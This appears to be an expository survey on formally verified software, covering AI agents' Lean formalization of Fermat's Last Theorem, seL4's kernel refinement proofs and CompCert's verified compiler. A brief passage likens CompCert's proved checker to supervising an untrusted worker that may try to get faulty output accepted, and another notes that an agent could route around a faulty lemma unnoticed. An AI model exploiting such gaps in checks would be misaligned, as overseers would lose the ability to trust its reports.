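The proof is very hard to read. The agents' comments mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping, so the team removed them before publication. Most helper lemmas have machine-generated names. More than 900 files exceed mathlib's 1,500-line limit, compared with only two files in mathlib itself.

The agents had to work out afterwards which of Mazur's arguments their proof followed. Early on Day 6, about five hours after they finished the part based on his work, a comment from the human reviewer led one agent to reread the statements. It concluded that the proof followed Mazur's 1977 argument about points of finite order, not the one in his 1978 paper, which the agent believed mathematicians cite more often here.

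Other AI-written Lean code has similar problems. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-generated libraries with mathlib and two other human-written ones. It left out the Fermat proof because building and analysing it took a lot of computation. The average proof contained 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims in the AI-generated libraries, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. To reuse such a claim elsewhere, someone must first turn it into a separate lemma. The AI systems also marked 14% to 37% of their declarations as private to one file, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-written libraries.

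Part of this may come from the code's purpose. The Fermat proof is a one-off, like the proofs in an archive that Mathlib's contributors keep. Those proofs contain 0.89 intermediate claims on average, about as many as the tidier AI-generated libraries. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose does not explain the difference in private declarations.

Many of the intermediate claims are also unnecessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 projects from OpenAI's collection and found that 40% of the proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% for mathlib. A reader of such a proof has to follow claims that contribute little to the argument.

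AI-written code can become more readable if someone asks for readability. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) compares two versions of a largely AI-written formalization. The later one had fewer long runs of intermediate claims and more named lemmas. Proofs about the agent's own definitions had been "extremely bad" but improved noticeably once the agent had built up basic results about those definitions. The improvement was uneven, and the paper still describes such code as more suitable for a searchable store of results than for a library like mathlib.

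Chen and colleagues' argument for auditing only the core implies that none of this affects trust in the theorem. They are right as far as the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem is concerned. Someone who reads the one-line goal and trusts mathlib's basic definitions and the checkers would gain almost no further certainty by reading 13 million lines.

Few mathematicians doubted the theorem. Buzzard says they learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work, because the agents seem to have followed the early literature faithfully. He values it mainly as a sign that AI will soon be able to check new research and expose gaps in published arguments. A proof that nobody reads is a poor way to expose those gaps. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández could report the mistake in Roby's 1965 paper because they were following his text. An agent that runs into a faulty lemma can prove a different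 one and carry on. The finished code would pass every check, and nobody would learn that the paper was wrong unless someone compared the two, as Asher did.

Reuse is another reason to want more than a correct top statement. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon", and the agents did build thousands of results on top of each other. But they were working towards one goal and could leave out whatever it did not need. Mathlib theorems are meant to be general, and the library's rules require contributors to understand everything that an AI has written for them. Mathlib also had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting in mid-2026. Claude suggested that people could write mathlib versions of the most useful parts, using the agents' files as a reference. Until someone does, the code is like the many AI-generated repositories that, according to *A Lean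 formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), have no clear place in the mathematical literature.

Auditing the top statement is enough when that statement contains everything people want from the work. If a requirement is missing, they can sometimes add it formally. For example, if the team had made the general modularity theorem a second goal, a version restricted to Frey curves would have failed the check. It is much harder to formally require that a proof be understandable or easy to maintain. Anthropic does not think formal proofs should replace explanations written for people, and it published a walk-through alongside the code. The kernel cannot check whether the walk-through describes the proof correctly.

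## seL4: an operating system kernel proved in layers

The goal of the seL4 proof is to show that an operating system kernel does only what its specification allows. The first complete version of that specification was 4,900 lines long, whereas the goal of Anthropic's Fermat run fits on one line.

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers kept it as small as they could. Device drivers, for example, run as ordinary programs. The kernel mainly manages memory, decides what runs next and passes messages between programs. A program needs a permission, called a capability, for almost every request it makes to the kernel. Heiser (2026), one of the designers, reports that seL4 now runs in security- and safety-critical systems.

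*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the original proof, which the team believe was the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. They worked in Isabelle, which also calls its placeholders "sorry". They removed the last one on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The proof covers the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code but leaves out 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Under certain assumptions, it guarantees that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and handles every request as specified, even if a program sends malicious input.

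### Three descriptions of the same kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each level agrees with the one above.

| Level | What it describes | Size | Proof linking it to the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each operation does | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | None |
| Executable specification | How it does it, with data structures and algorithms | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | 110,000 lines |
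| C code | The program that runs | 8,700 lines of C | 55,000 lines |

The link between levels is refinement. A program C refines a specification A if everything C can do is something A allows:

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A).

A behaviour is a sequence of states the system passes through. The two levels may store information differently inside the kernel, but what users can see must match. If A allows several results, C may produce any one of them.

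A kernel has far too many behaviours to list, so the team proved refinement one step at a time. They defined a relation R that holds between a state s of the detailed system and a state σ of the simpler one when both represent the same situation. They then had to show that

if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed system can go from s to s′, then the simpler one can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

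If the two systems start in matching states, repeating this argument covers runs of any length. The team proved this correspondence once between the C code and the executable specification, and once between the executable and abstract specifications. Together, the two results imply that the C code refines the abstract specification.

A thread (a running piece of a program) gives up its turn on the processor with the system call `yield`. Suppose an editor and a browser are ready to run at priority 200, and a backup is ready at priority 100. A printer driver has priority 250 but is waiting for a message. The editor is running and calls `yield`.

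- **Abstract specification.** The kernel may switch to any thread that is ready, or to a special idle thread that does nothing. It could therefore choose the editor, the browser, the backup or the idle thread.
- **Executable specification.** The kernel keeps a queue for each priority and searches from the highest down. It finds the printer driver, sees that it isn't ready and removes it from its queue. At priority 200 the editor has moved to the back, so the kernel chooses the browser.
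- **C code.** The kernel carries out the same search with arrays and pointers.

Before the call, all three levels have the same threads ready and the same one running. Afterwards, the browser is the running thread in the C code. The abstract specification also allows that choice, so the states still match. The abstract specification has no queues, so removing the printer driver from a queue needs no matching step there.

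A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the scheduling part of the abstract specification, although the computer would never do any work. Anyone who needs the kernel to respect priorities has to rely on the executable specification, which fixes the order of the search. Leaving choices open made the abstract specification shorter and easier to reason about, but weakened its guarantee.

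### Kernel designers and proof engineers

Operating system developers usually start from the details of the hardware because they want speed, while people who write proofs prefer simple models. The two groups worked from a shared prototype in Haskell, a programming language that both could use. The designers could run real programs on the prototype with simulated hardware, and a tool translated the prototype into the executable specification. They then rewrote the kernel in C by hand to optimize it, and finished a first version in three weeks. Nobody had to trust the translation tool, because the proof is about the specification it produced, not the Haskell prototype.

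The prototype let the designers and proof engineers work in parallel. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) traces this through the project's records. The proof engineers developed their tools while the designers built a reduced kernel without interrupts. They then compared that kernel with the abstract specification while the designers completed the design and wrote the C code. Finally, the proof engineers extended their work to the full kernel and proved the C code correct.

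Scholze's volunteers had to formalize a theorem that already existed, but the seL4 team could change the kernel itself when a proof was too hard. They made several choices with this in mind:

- Most system calls first check the request and then carry it out. The checking phase changes nothing, so it cannot damage anything. The second phase never fails, so the kernel never has to undo half-finished work.
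- The kernel ignores interrupts while it is working, except at a few chosen points. There it saves its progress, deals with the interrupt and restarts the operation.
- Programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory. The team had to prove only that the kernel carries out those decisions correctly.
- The programmers gave up some features of C, such as taking the address of a local variable.

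Klein and colleagues think these constraints often improved the design. Message passing remained nearly as fast as in the best comparable kernels, but the constraints slowed responses to interrupts more. In 2014 the team could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, although the longest delay they observed was 95 microseconds. They thought an unverified version could guarantee about 60 microseconds by allowing interrupts at more points, but each added point would make the kernel harder to verify.

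### What the proof cost and what it found

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries. Of the 11 spent on seL4 itself, about eight went into proving the link between the two specifications and less than three into proving the link to the C code. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years, since they could reuse the tools.

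Linking the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half corrected mistakes in the design or algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. A failed refinement proof shows that two descriptions disagree, but people still have to decide which one is wrong. Unlike a theorem on Prove2Me, which is fixed, the seL4 specification was therefore revised as the team learned more about the kernel.

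Student projects and work on a version for other processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered 144 more. This shows how many defects can remain in a small program that people are already using. The counts don't fairly compare proof with testing, because the first 16 came up during ordinary use and not in a systematic search.

The team found different kinds of mistakes in the two stages. While linking the specifications, they found operations that broke a property needed elsewhere, as well as missing input checks. In the C code they found mainly typing errors, misreadings of the specification and places that someone had forgotten to update. On Arm processors, for instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for zero. None of the errors in the C code involved a flawed algorithm,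 because the team had already corrected the algorithms at the level above. Many could still crash the kernel or create a security hole.

### Properties that must hold everywhere

Within each level, the team divided the proof by function. Most C functions have a counterpart in both specifications, so a proof engineer could show that three short pieces of code do the same job and then combine the results. The functions share memory, which limits how far the proof can be divided this way.

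In the C code, the scheduler's queues are chains in which each thread points to the next and previous ones. Only a few functions are meant to change these pointers, but any function that writes to memory might overwrite one by accident, so the team had to prove that nothing in the kernel damages the queues. This is an example of an invariant, a property that every operation must preserve, and the team proved more than 150 of them. With m invariants and n operations, there are m × n combinations to consider, so a new operation adds m more and a new invariant adds n. Isabelle proved many of the easy cases automatically. Even so, invariants took 80% of the effort of linking the two specifications, and matching the operations themselves took the other 20%.

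The deletion of objects shows why a reviewer cannot judge some code in isolation. Before reusing a region of memory, the kernel has to be sure that nothing still refers to the objects in it. Searching the whole memory would be slow. Instead, the kernel looks at a tree that records which capabilities came from which others, and it checks whether the region's capability has any descendants. In simplified form, that one check is enough because of three invariants:

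1. Any capability for an object in the region is a descendant of the region's capability.
2. If an object refers to other objects, a capability for it exists somewhere.
3. If x refers to y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

If there are no descendants, the first invariant implies that no capabilities exist for objects in the region. The second then implies that none of those objects refers to anything, and the third implies that nothing refers to them, since they would otherwise contain a reference leading back. The kernel can therefore safely reuse the memory. Someone who read only the deletion code would see a single comparison and could not tell whether it was sufficient, because that depends on how the rest of the kernel behaves.

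Invariants also explain why the size of a change says little about how much work it will cause. Klein and colleagues give these examples:

| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
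| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| A new rule for the scheduler's queues | Small edits in many places | 9 person-months |

A reply capability lets a program answer one message. The kernel creates it when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions. With them, it also did so while passing messages, and the team had to show that the conditions held there too. Some didn't, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

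The scheduler change concerned threads like the printer driver in the earlier example, which stayed in a queue although it was not ready to run. Clearing out many such threads could take a long time. The change added a new invariant that every thread in a queue must be ready to run, and almost every part of the kernel that deals with scheduling affects it.

Adding a feature to seL4 can make an established property false in a part of the kernel that nobody has edited, whereas a proved lemma in the mathematical projects stays true when someone adds another lemma. The seL4 team reruns all the proofs in the proof assistant after each change, so they at least find out what they have broken.

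The layers helped contain changes that affected only speed. For example, an engineer proved that a faster route for common messages behaves exactly like the normal one. The proof took about five person-months and mostly affected the link to the C code. It also uncovered a few faults in rare cases. The fixes temporarily increased the time to send a message from 224 processor cycles to 259.

### What the first proof assumed

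The original proof stopped at the C code, so it relied on everything between that code and the physical machine. Later work removed one of its main assumptions:

| Assumption in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly, and Isabelle's model of C matches the compiler's | Largely replaced by a check of the compiled program |
| The assembly code is correct, including the code that switches between threads | Still assumed |
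| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Still assumed |
| The start-up code is correct | Still outside the proof |
| The hardware works as described | Still assumed |

The team first tried CompCert, a compiler that comes with its own correctness proof. The verified kernel crashed when they compiled it with CompCert. The fault was in their instructions for assembling the final program, which relied on behavior of GCC, their usual compiler, that the C standard does not guarantee. They fixed this easily.

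A second mismatch was harder to remove. seL4 deliberately converts some integers into memory addresses. The C standard does not define the result, but most compilers do what kernel programmers expect. The team's model of C in Isabelle allows these conversions. The team understood CompCert's theorem to cover only programs that follow the standard here. Because the two proofs relied on different definitions of what the C code means, they could both be correct without combining into a guarantee for the compiled kernel.

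The team then checked the compiled code directly. For each function, one tool turned the machine code into a logical description of its effects. Other tools translated this description and the C version into a common form, and automatic provers tried to show that the machine code refines the C code. At GCC's first optimization level, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that control hardware directly, which the team had already assumed to be correct. At the higher level that is usually used, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. The check also failed on the faster message route, which contains some of the same hardware instructions.

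This work took about two person-years and found no genuine compiler faults. It replaced trust in an entire compiler with trust in the comparison tool, the automatic provers and a model of Arm instructions that other researchers had tested extensively against real processors. It also made the translation from C into Isabelle less critical, because the machine code should fail to match a translation that misrepresented the program.

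### Proving that the specification is secure

A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification permits insecure behavior. After 2009 the team therefore proved two security properties of the abstract specification. The first is integrity, which means that a program cannot change anything it has no permission to change, and the second is that programs cannot gain more authority than a stated policy allows. Because of refinement, both properties also hold for the C code, so the team never had to look at that code again. The two proofs took 7.4 person-months, and the team estimated that working directly on the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

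Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot obtain information it has no permission to read, was harder because refinement does not automatically preserve it. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a visible value to either 0 or 1. The kernel's C code could always set it to the opposite of another program's secret bit. Both values are allowed, so the code would refine the specification, but anyone who saw the value could work out the secret.

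The specification had left choices of this kind open, including which thread to run next. The team wrote a second version that fixed every choice whose result a program could notice. They also changed the scheduler, because its decisions could reveal what other programs were doing. The new scheduler divides programs into groups and gives the groups turns on a fixed timetable.

They could then define confidentiality by comparing two runs. The runs start in states that look the same to a program P but may differ elsewhere. If the policy lets the currently running program send information to P, the starting states must also look the same to that program. Confidentiality requires that the states still look the same to P after one step. The whole effort took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of it spent making the specification deterministic and repairing the earlier proofs.

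The theorem applies only to systems that meet certain conditions. For instance, devices must not write directly to memory, and all interrupts except the timer's must be off. The theorem also establishes very little about timing, because the formal models contain no clock. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If one program pushes another's data out of the cache, the second program takes longer to read that data again and can measure the delay. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, explains that protecting the contents of memory is not enough, because merely accessing memory changes the state of the hardware in this way.

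Researchers at UNSW Sydney are working on a proof that seL4 prevents such leaks. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that this work relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The proof will therefore hold only for processors that follow the contract. Sison also describes a gap between the kernel's specification and the simpler account of system calls needed to verify programs running on seL4.

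### The proofs and the remaining faults in 2025 and 2026

Each proof applies to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors. A 2024 status report from seL4's developers counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. In 2026 the verification company Proofcraft completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors and proved the real-time version of the kernel correct on RISC-V processors. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that verification of the kernel running on several processor cores was still in progress in July. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers start-up, debugging interfaces or the hardware that controls devices' access to memory.

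Developers have continued to find serious faults outside the proofs. The November release notes of seL4 (2025) describe one that could crash the kernel, but only in unverified configurations. Two faults in the July release notes of seL4 (2026) also affected verified configurations. In the first, the kernel did not check whether a piece of memory was still in use before performing cache maintenance on it, which could crash the system. The second, in the code that switches between threads, could let one thread overwrite a value belonging to another. The proofs had assumed that both parts were correct.

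Release 17.0.0 later fixed more problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them. This work concentrated on code outside the proofs, so it doesn't show what the same scrutiny would find in the proved code.

Every earlier version of seL4 for the affected processors had the cache fault. In 2009, Klein and colleagues stated the assumption behind it, that cache operations do not affect the C program's memory as long as the kernel uses them correctly. They also suggested adding conditions to the code about how the kernel should use these operations, which proof engineers would then have to prove. A condition that the memory must still be in use could have exposed the missing check.

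## CompCert: a compiler proved pass by pass

The seL4 proof was about C code, but computers run machine code. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, to close this kind of gap. They wrote most of it in Rocq and proved that the code it produces behaves as the C source allows. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) points out that people almost always verify a program's source code, so a compiler bug can mean that what they proved doesn't hold for the compiled program. Some developers of critical software had responded by switching off optimizations and checking the generated assembly code by hand.

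### What the theorem guarantees

A program's behaviour, for this purpose, is what someone outside it can observe: its inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". Going wrong means doing something that has no defined result, such as reading past the end of an array. A program is safe if it cannot go wrong. When CompCert compiles a source program S into C, the theorem guarantees that

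if S is safe, then behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S).

This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof, with an added condition. Requiring the two sets to be equal would be too strict. The C language often leaves open which part of an expression a program evaluates first, and the compiler has to choose. Compilers also delete unused computations, so if S divides by zero but never uses the result, CompCert may remove the division, and then C runs normally where S would have gone wrong.

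The theorem doesn't cover unsafe source programs, so somebody has to establish safety separately. It also applies only when compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, as Leroy notes, so people have to test whether CompCert compiles the programs they care about. The 2009 proof also assumed unlimited memory, but a compiled program may need more than its source suggests and can run out. The proof left out the parser, the assembler and the linker.

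### Joining fourteen proofs

In 2009, the verified part of CompCert translated programs through eight intermediate languages in 14 passes. One pass simplifies C's loops, for example, and another chooses instructions for the processor. Every language has a formal definition of what its programs do, and every pass has its own preservation theorem.

Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the next turns I into C. If S is safe, the first theorem shows that every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S. None of those goes wrong, so I is safe too. The second theorem therefore applies, and

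behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(I) ⊆ behaviours(S).

Further passes extend the chain in the same way. To prove a pass correct, someone needs the definitions of the languages on either side of it but not the proofs of the other passes. The definitions of the first and last languages have to be right, but users don't have to trust the definitions of the intermediate ones. A mistake in an intermediate definition would either block a proof or leave the final theorem true, as a misdescribed lemma would in Lean.

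The seL4 proof matched each step of the detailed system with a step of the simpler one. CompCert's proofs mostly go the other way, from the source program S to the compiled program C, because one source instruction often becomes several machine instructions. On its own, this shows that C can do what S does, but not that C can do nothing else. But the assembly language that CompCert produces is deterministic, so C has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. If S allows that behaviour, then C cannot do anything that S doesn't allow.

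### Skipping instructions that do nothing

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, gives the details of each pass from the middle of the compiler down to assembly code. One of the simplest is branch tunnelling. Earlier passes leave behind no-ops, instructions that do nothing except lead to the next one, and branch tunnelling redirects the program past them. Take this fragment:

```text
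1: add 1 to x, go to 2
2: do nothing,  go to 3
3: do nothing,  go to 4
4: print x
```

Let D(l) be the line a program reaches from line l after skipping any no-ops. Here D(1) = 1, and D(2), D(3) and D(4) are all 4. The pass replaces each destination l with D(l), so line 1 now leads straight to line 4.

To prove that this is harmless, Leroy defined when a state of the original program matches a state of the new one. If the original is at line l, the new program must be at D(l), with the same values in its variables and memory. The proof then follows the original one step at a time:

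- The original runs line 1 and moves to line 2. The new program runs line 1 and moves to line 4. Since D(2) = 4, the states match.
- The original moves from line 2 to line 3. The new program stays at line 4, which is also D(3), so the states still match.
- The original moves from line 3 to line 4, and the new program stays where it is again.
- Both programs print x.

Allowing the new program to stay still creates a loophole. If the original could pass through no-ops forever, a new program that had stopped completely would match it at every step, although one runs forever and the other is stuck. Leroy closed the loophole by counting the no-ops still to be skipped, which is 2 at line 2, 1 at line 3 and 0 at line 4. Whenever the original takes a step from s to s′, one of two things must hold:

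- the new program takes a matching step, or
- it stays still, nothing observable happens, and count(s′) < count(s).

A whole number cannot keep falling forever, so the new program must eventually move.

A no-op can lead back to itself, and a compiler that tried to follow such a loop to its end would never finish. The pass therefore keeps one no-op in each such loop, so the compiled program runs forever, as the original does. An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested a way to do this.

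### How small to make a pass

Leroy first tried to combine branch tunnelling with the next pass, which arranges the instructions in a list. The proof was harder than he expected, so he separated the two passes. An early version of CompCert also used a single pass to assign variables to registers, move values between registers and memory, and arrange the arguments of function calls. Splitting that pass in two made the proofs simpler overall. In his experience, the difficulty of a proof grows faster than the number of things a pass does.

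But the more passes there are, the more guarantees they need from one another. For example, a called function may overwrite certain registers, so the pass that assigns registers avoids keeping anything there that the program will need after the call, and later passes rely on this. CompCert writes this guarantee into the definition of the language between them, where every call sets those registers to an undefined value. Later passes can then put anything in them.

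Certain code must preserve a register's contents, even though a later pass decides what those contents are. Leroy had to write the later pass's decisions into the definition of the earlier language. He found such definitions "uncomfortably dependent on the effect of later compilation passes" and left finding a better method as an open problem. A change to a late pass can therefore force a change to an earlier language, so the passes are less independent than they appear from the chain of theorems.

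### Proving the work or proving the checker

People can establish that a pass is correct in two ways. They can prove that the pass itself always preserves behaviour, as Leroy did for branch tunnelling. Or they can let unproved code do the work and prove only a checker, which accepts or rejects each result. If the checker rejects a result, CompCert reports an error and produces no code. The theorem about the checker is

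if check(S, C) = true, then C preserves the behaviour of S.

The main example is register allocation. Intermediate programs can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers, and the rest of the variables have to go in slower memory. Two variables can share a register as long as the program never needs both values at once. Consider a program that reads two numbers and prints their sum:

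```text
1: x = read()
2: y = read()
3: z = x + y
4: print z
```

After line 2 the program needs both x and y, so they must be in different places. After line 3 it needs only z, which can reuse the register that held x.

CompCert first works out which variables the program still needs at each line. It then draws a graph with a link between any two variables that must not share a place. Choosing places is now like colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ. Finding a good colouring is hard, and so is proving that a program for it is correct, so CompCert leaves this step to unproved code. The checker then goes through the graph and confirms that

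1. linked variables have different places,
2. no variable is in a register that the graph rules out for it, and
3. whole numbers and pointers are in places of one type, and decimal numbers in places of the other.

If the unproved code put both x and y in register R3, the second number would overwrite the first. The checker would find the same register at both ends of a link and reject the result.

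Leroy still had to prove that these conditions are enough. It would be too strict to require every variable to keep the same value in both programs. With x and z sharing R3, the register holds the sum after line 3, while x in the original still holds the first number. The difference is harmless because the program never uses x again. The proof therefore requires only that

value of v in the original = value in place(v)

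for every variable v that the program still needs at that point. Leroy had never seen this property spelled out in the literature on compilers, although it captures what register allocation has to achieve.

### When a checker is cheaper

A checker saves work if it is smaller and simpler than the code it checks. Leroy found this to be the case for advanced optimizations, which use elaborate heuristics. His colleague Jean-Baptiste Tristan used checkers for two of them, including one that reorders instructions to suit the processor. The proofs were fairly simple and did not depend on the optimizer's heuristics.

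Direct proof worked better for basic optimizations and for passes that only translate one language into another, probably because a checker for a plain translation would have to handle nearly everything the translation does. *Register Allocation By Model Transformer Semantics* (2012) also points out that people do a direct proof once, whereas a checker has to run every time someone compiles a program. A checked pass can also fail while a user is compiling a program. If the pass is an optimization, the compiler can discard the rejected result and keep the code it had before the pass.

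A single pass can also combine the two methods. To arrange instructions in a list, unproved code generates an order, and a checker confirms that it includes every reachable instruction and repeats none. Proved code then writes out the list, adding jumps where the order requires them. Leroy was pleasantly surprised that these two conditions were enough. Developers can try any way of choosing the order without redoing a proof.

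A proved checker is the closest match in these projects to supervising an untrusted worker. Its theorem covers every possible proposal, so nobody has to read the colouring code, even if whoever wrote it was careless or trying to get a faulty program accepted. A proof kernel offers similar protection, but it needs a full proof of each result. The colouring code has to supply only an answer, because Leroy has already proved that any answer meeting the conditions is safe.

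This works because Leroy could state exactly what makes a colouring safe, and because checking a colouring is much easier than finding a good one. It also depends on the graph being complete. If the link between x and y were missing, the checker would accept an allocation that destroys a value. Leroy therefore proved that the graph contains every link it needs, rather than trusting unproved code to build it. Similarly, checking every item on a checklist gives a supervisor little protection if an untrusted worker drew up the list.

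The checker also does not test how fast the compiled program runs. Unproved code that put every variable in memory would pass all three tests, and the compiled program would be correct but slow. Leroy measured speed separately by running test programs.

### Programs in more than one file

Programmers usually split a program into files, compile each file separately, and join the results with a linker. *A Compositional Semantics for Verified Separate Compilation & Linking* (Ramananandro, Shao and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes vertical composition, which joins the proofs of successive compiler passes, from horizontal composition, which joins results about separate modules. CompCert's original theorem supported only vertical composition. Leroy acknowledged in 2009 that CompCert could compile files separately, but that the proof assumed the whole program had been compiled at once.

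A file that calls a function in another file is not a complete program, so it has no behaviour of its own for the compiler to preserve. The 2009 proof covered calls to functions outside the program, but only as input and output that could not change the program's memory. An ordinary function in another file may well change that memory.

*Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes a real bug that fell within this gap. In its example, the first file sets a variable x to 1, writes 0 to the location a constant pointer refers to, and prints x + x. The second file defines the pointer to refer to x. The program should print 0, but it printed 2 when the files were compiled separately. CompCert's analysis of the first file relied on an assumption about constants defined elsewhere that holds only if the compiler can see the whole program. The bug did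 not contradict the original theorem, because it could not occur in a program compiled as a single file.

Kang and colleagues found it while extending the proof to separate compilation. They wanted to show that if CompCert compiles the files S₁, …, Sₙ into C₁, …, Cₙ, then

behaviours(C₁ + … + Cₙ) ⊆ behaviours(S₁ + … + Sₙ),

where + stands for linking. The condition that the source is safe still applies. Every file goes through the same passes, so they could consider one pass at a time, applied to all the files together. For 13 of the 19 passes, compiling the files and then linking them gives exactly the same result as linking them first:

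T(S₁) + T(S₂) = T(S₁ + S₂).

Applying the old theorem about T to the linked program then immediately gives the new one. The other six passes rely on an analysis of the program, so the team had to show that analyzing a single file gives the same conclusions as analyzing the whole program, or more cautious ones. The analysis with the bug did not meet this condition, and fixing it made the rest of the proof straightforward.

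This took less than two person-months, much of which the team spent understanding the existing proofs. The new proof was 2% longer than the old one, or 3% longer when the team also allowed different optimizations for different files. CompCert's developers adopted the approach in version 2.7, according to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022).

### Linking with code from elsewhere

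Kang and colleagues kept the effort low by assuming that CompCert compiles every file. But programmers also link C with handwritten assembly code, especially in operating systems. Several other projects address this case.

*Compositional CompCert* (Stewart, Beringer and colleagues, 2015) came before the lightweight approach and was more ambitious. Stewart and colleagues explain that separate compilation is difficult to verify for C because of how functions use memory. Each running function has a block of memory for its variables, and the compiler also stores its own values there. If the function passes the address of a variable to another module, that module has a pointer into a block containing data that does not exist in the source program. The proof has to establish which parts of the block other modules may touch. Stewart and colleagues developed a new kind of simulation for this, along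 with a language-independent model of linking. Kang and colleagues report that this approach required significant changes to CompCert's original proofs.

Another extension, CompCertX, made the problem easier by restricting the programs it covered. For example, two modules could not depend on each other. Song, Cho and colleagues developed CompCertM to remove the restrictions of these earlier systems.

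CompCertO changes what the theorem is about. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025), which builds on CompCertO, explains that it describes a module by the calls the module can receive and make. A call consists of a function, its arguments and the current memory, and the reply consists of a result and the new memory. Linking two modules turns calls between them into internal steps. Because calls and replies include memory, CompCertO can describe an outside function that changes memory, which the 2009 proof could not do.

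| System | What it lets people conclude | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The lightweight approach | Files that CompCert compiled separately behave, once linked, as the linked C files allow | Under two person-months and 2–3% more proof |
| Compositional CompCert | The guarantee also covers C linked with assembly code | A new kind of simulation and major changes to the old proofs |
| CompCertM | The same, without restrictions such as CompCertX's ban on mutual dependence | A more compositional proof method than separate compilation needs |
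| CompCertO | A module on its own is correct, whatever it is linked with, if the other modules respect the interface | A definition of the interface for each language, and a proof that each pass respects it |

For someone who uses only CompCert and C, the lightweight approach gives nearly all the benefit for a small part of the work. The stronger theorems are worth the extra work when some of the code comes from another source, but they can be hard to use if they expose details of the compiler's passes. *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* (2023) therefore relates each source module directly to its compiled version, without mentioning the steps between.

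Other verified compilers have the same difficulty. *Linking as Evaluation* (2026) reports that some passes of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq, give different results depending on whether linking comes before or after them.

### Effort and industrial use

By 2009 CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler itself accounted for 14% of the lines, the definitions of the languages for 10% and the proof for 76%. Most passes needed between 1,500 and 3,000 lines. The division into passes also helped when Leroy adapted the back end, which produces assembly code, to a second type of processor. He kept about three-quarters of its 37,500 lines and added 8,800. The port took three weeks, and reorganizing the code to make future ports easier took another three.

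Proofs of this kind may soon need much less human work. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) presents a tool that can automatically prove a compiler correct for a language the tool has never handled before.

Users of the verified compiler give up a modest amount of speed. On 17 test programs, code from CompCert ran on average 7% slower than code from GCC at its first optimization level and 12% slower than at its second. Leroy considered this fast enough for critical embedded software, such as the programs that control aircraft.

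The German company AbsInt sells CompCert commercially, and researchers can use it for free. The latest version, 3.18, came out in August 2026. *Closing the Gap* (Schommer, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the first formally verified optimizing compiler on the market, meant for safety-critical software. The alternative for such software is often to turn off almost all optimizations, because that makes it easier to get a compiler approved, according to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021). But the same paper reports that when developers adapted seL4 to compile with CompCert, the resulting kernel was too slow.

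## Faults found in verified systems

CompCert has sometimes silently produced wrong code, even though Rocq accepts its proof. This can happen because every proof about a program relies on a trusted base, which is everything unproved that must be right for the guarantee to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into formal models of parts of the system (such as the processor), parts with no formal model (such as the operating system), and the tools that check the proof. Several researchers have searched verified software for faults and recorded where they found them.

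### How researchers searched

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They spent three years using it to test 11 compilers. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. The method doesn't require knowing the correct output in advance, but each test program must have exactly one correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour listed in the C standard.

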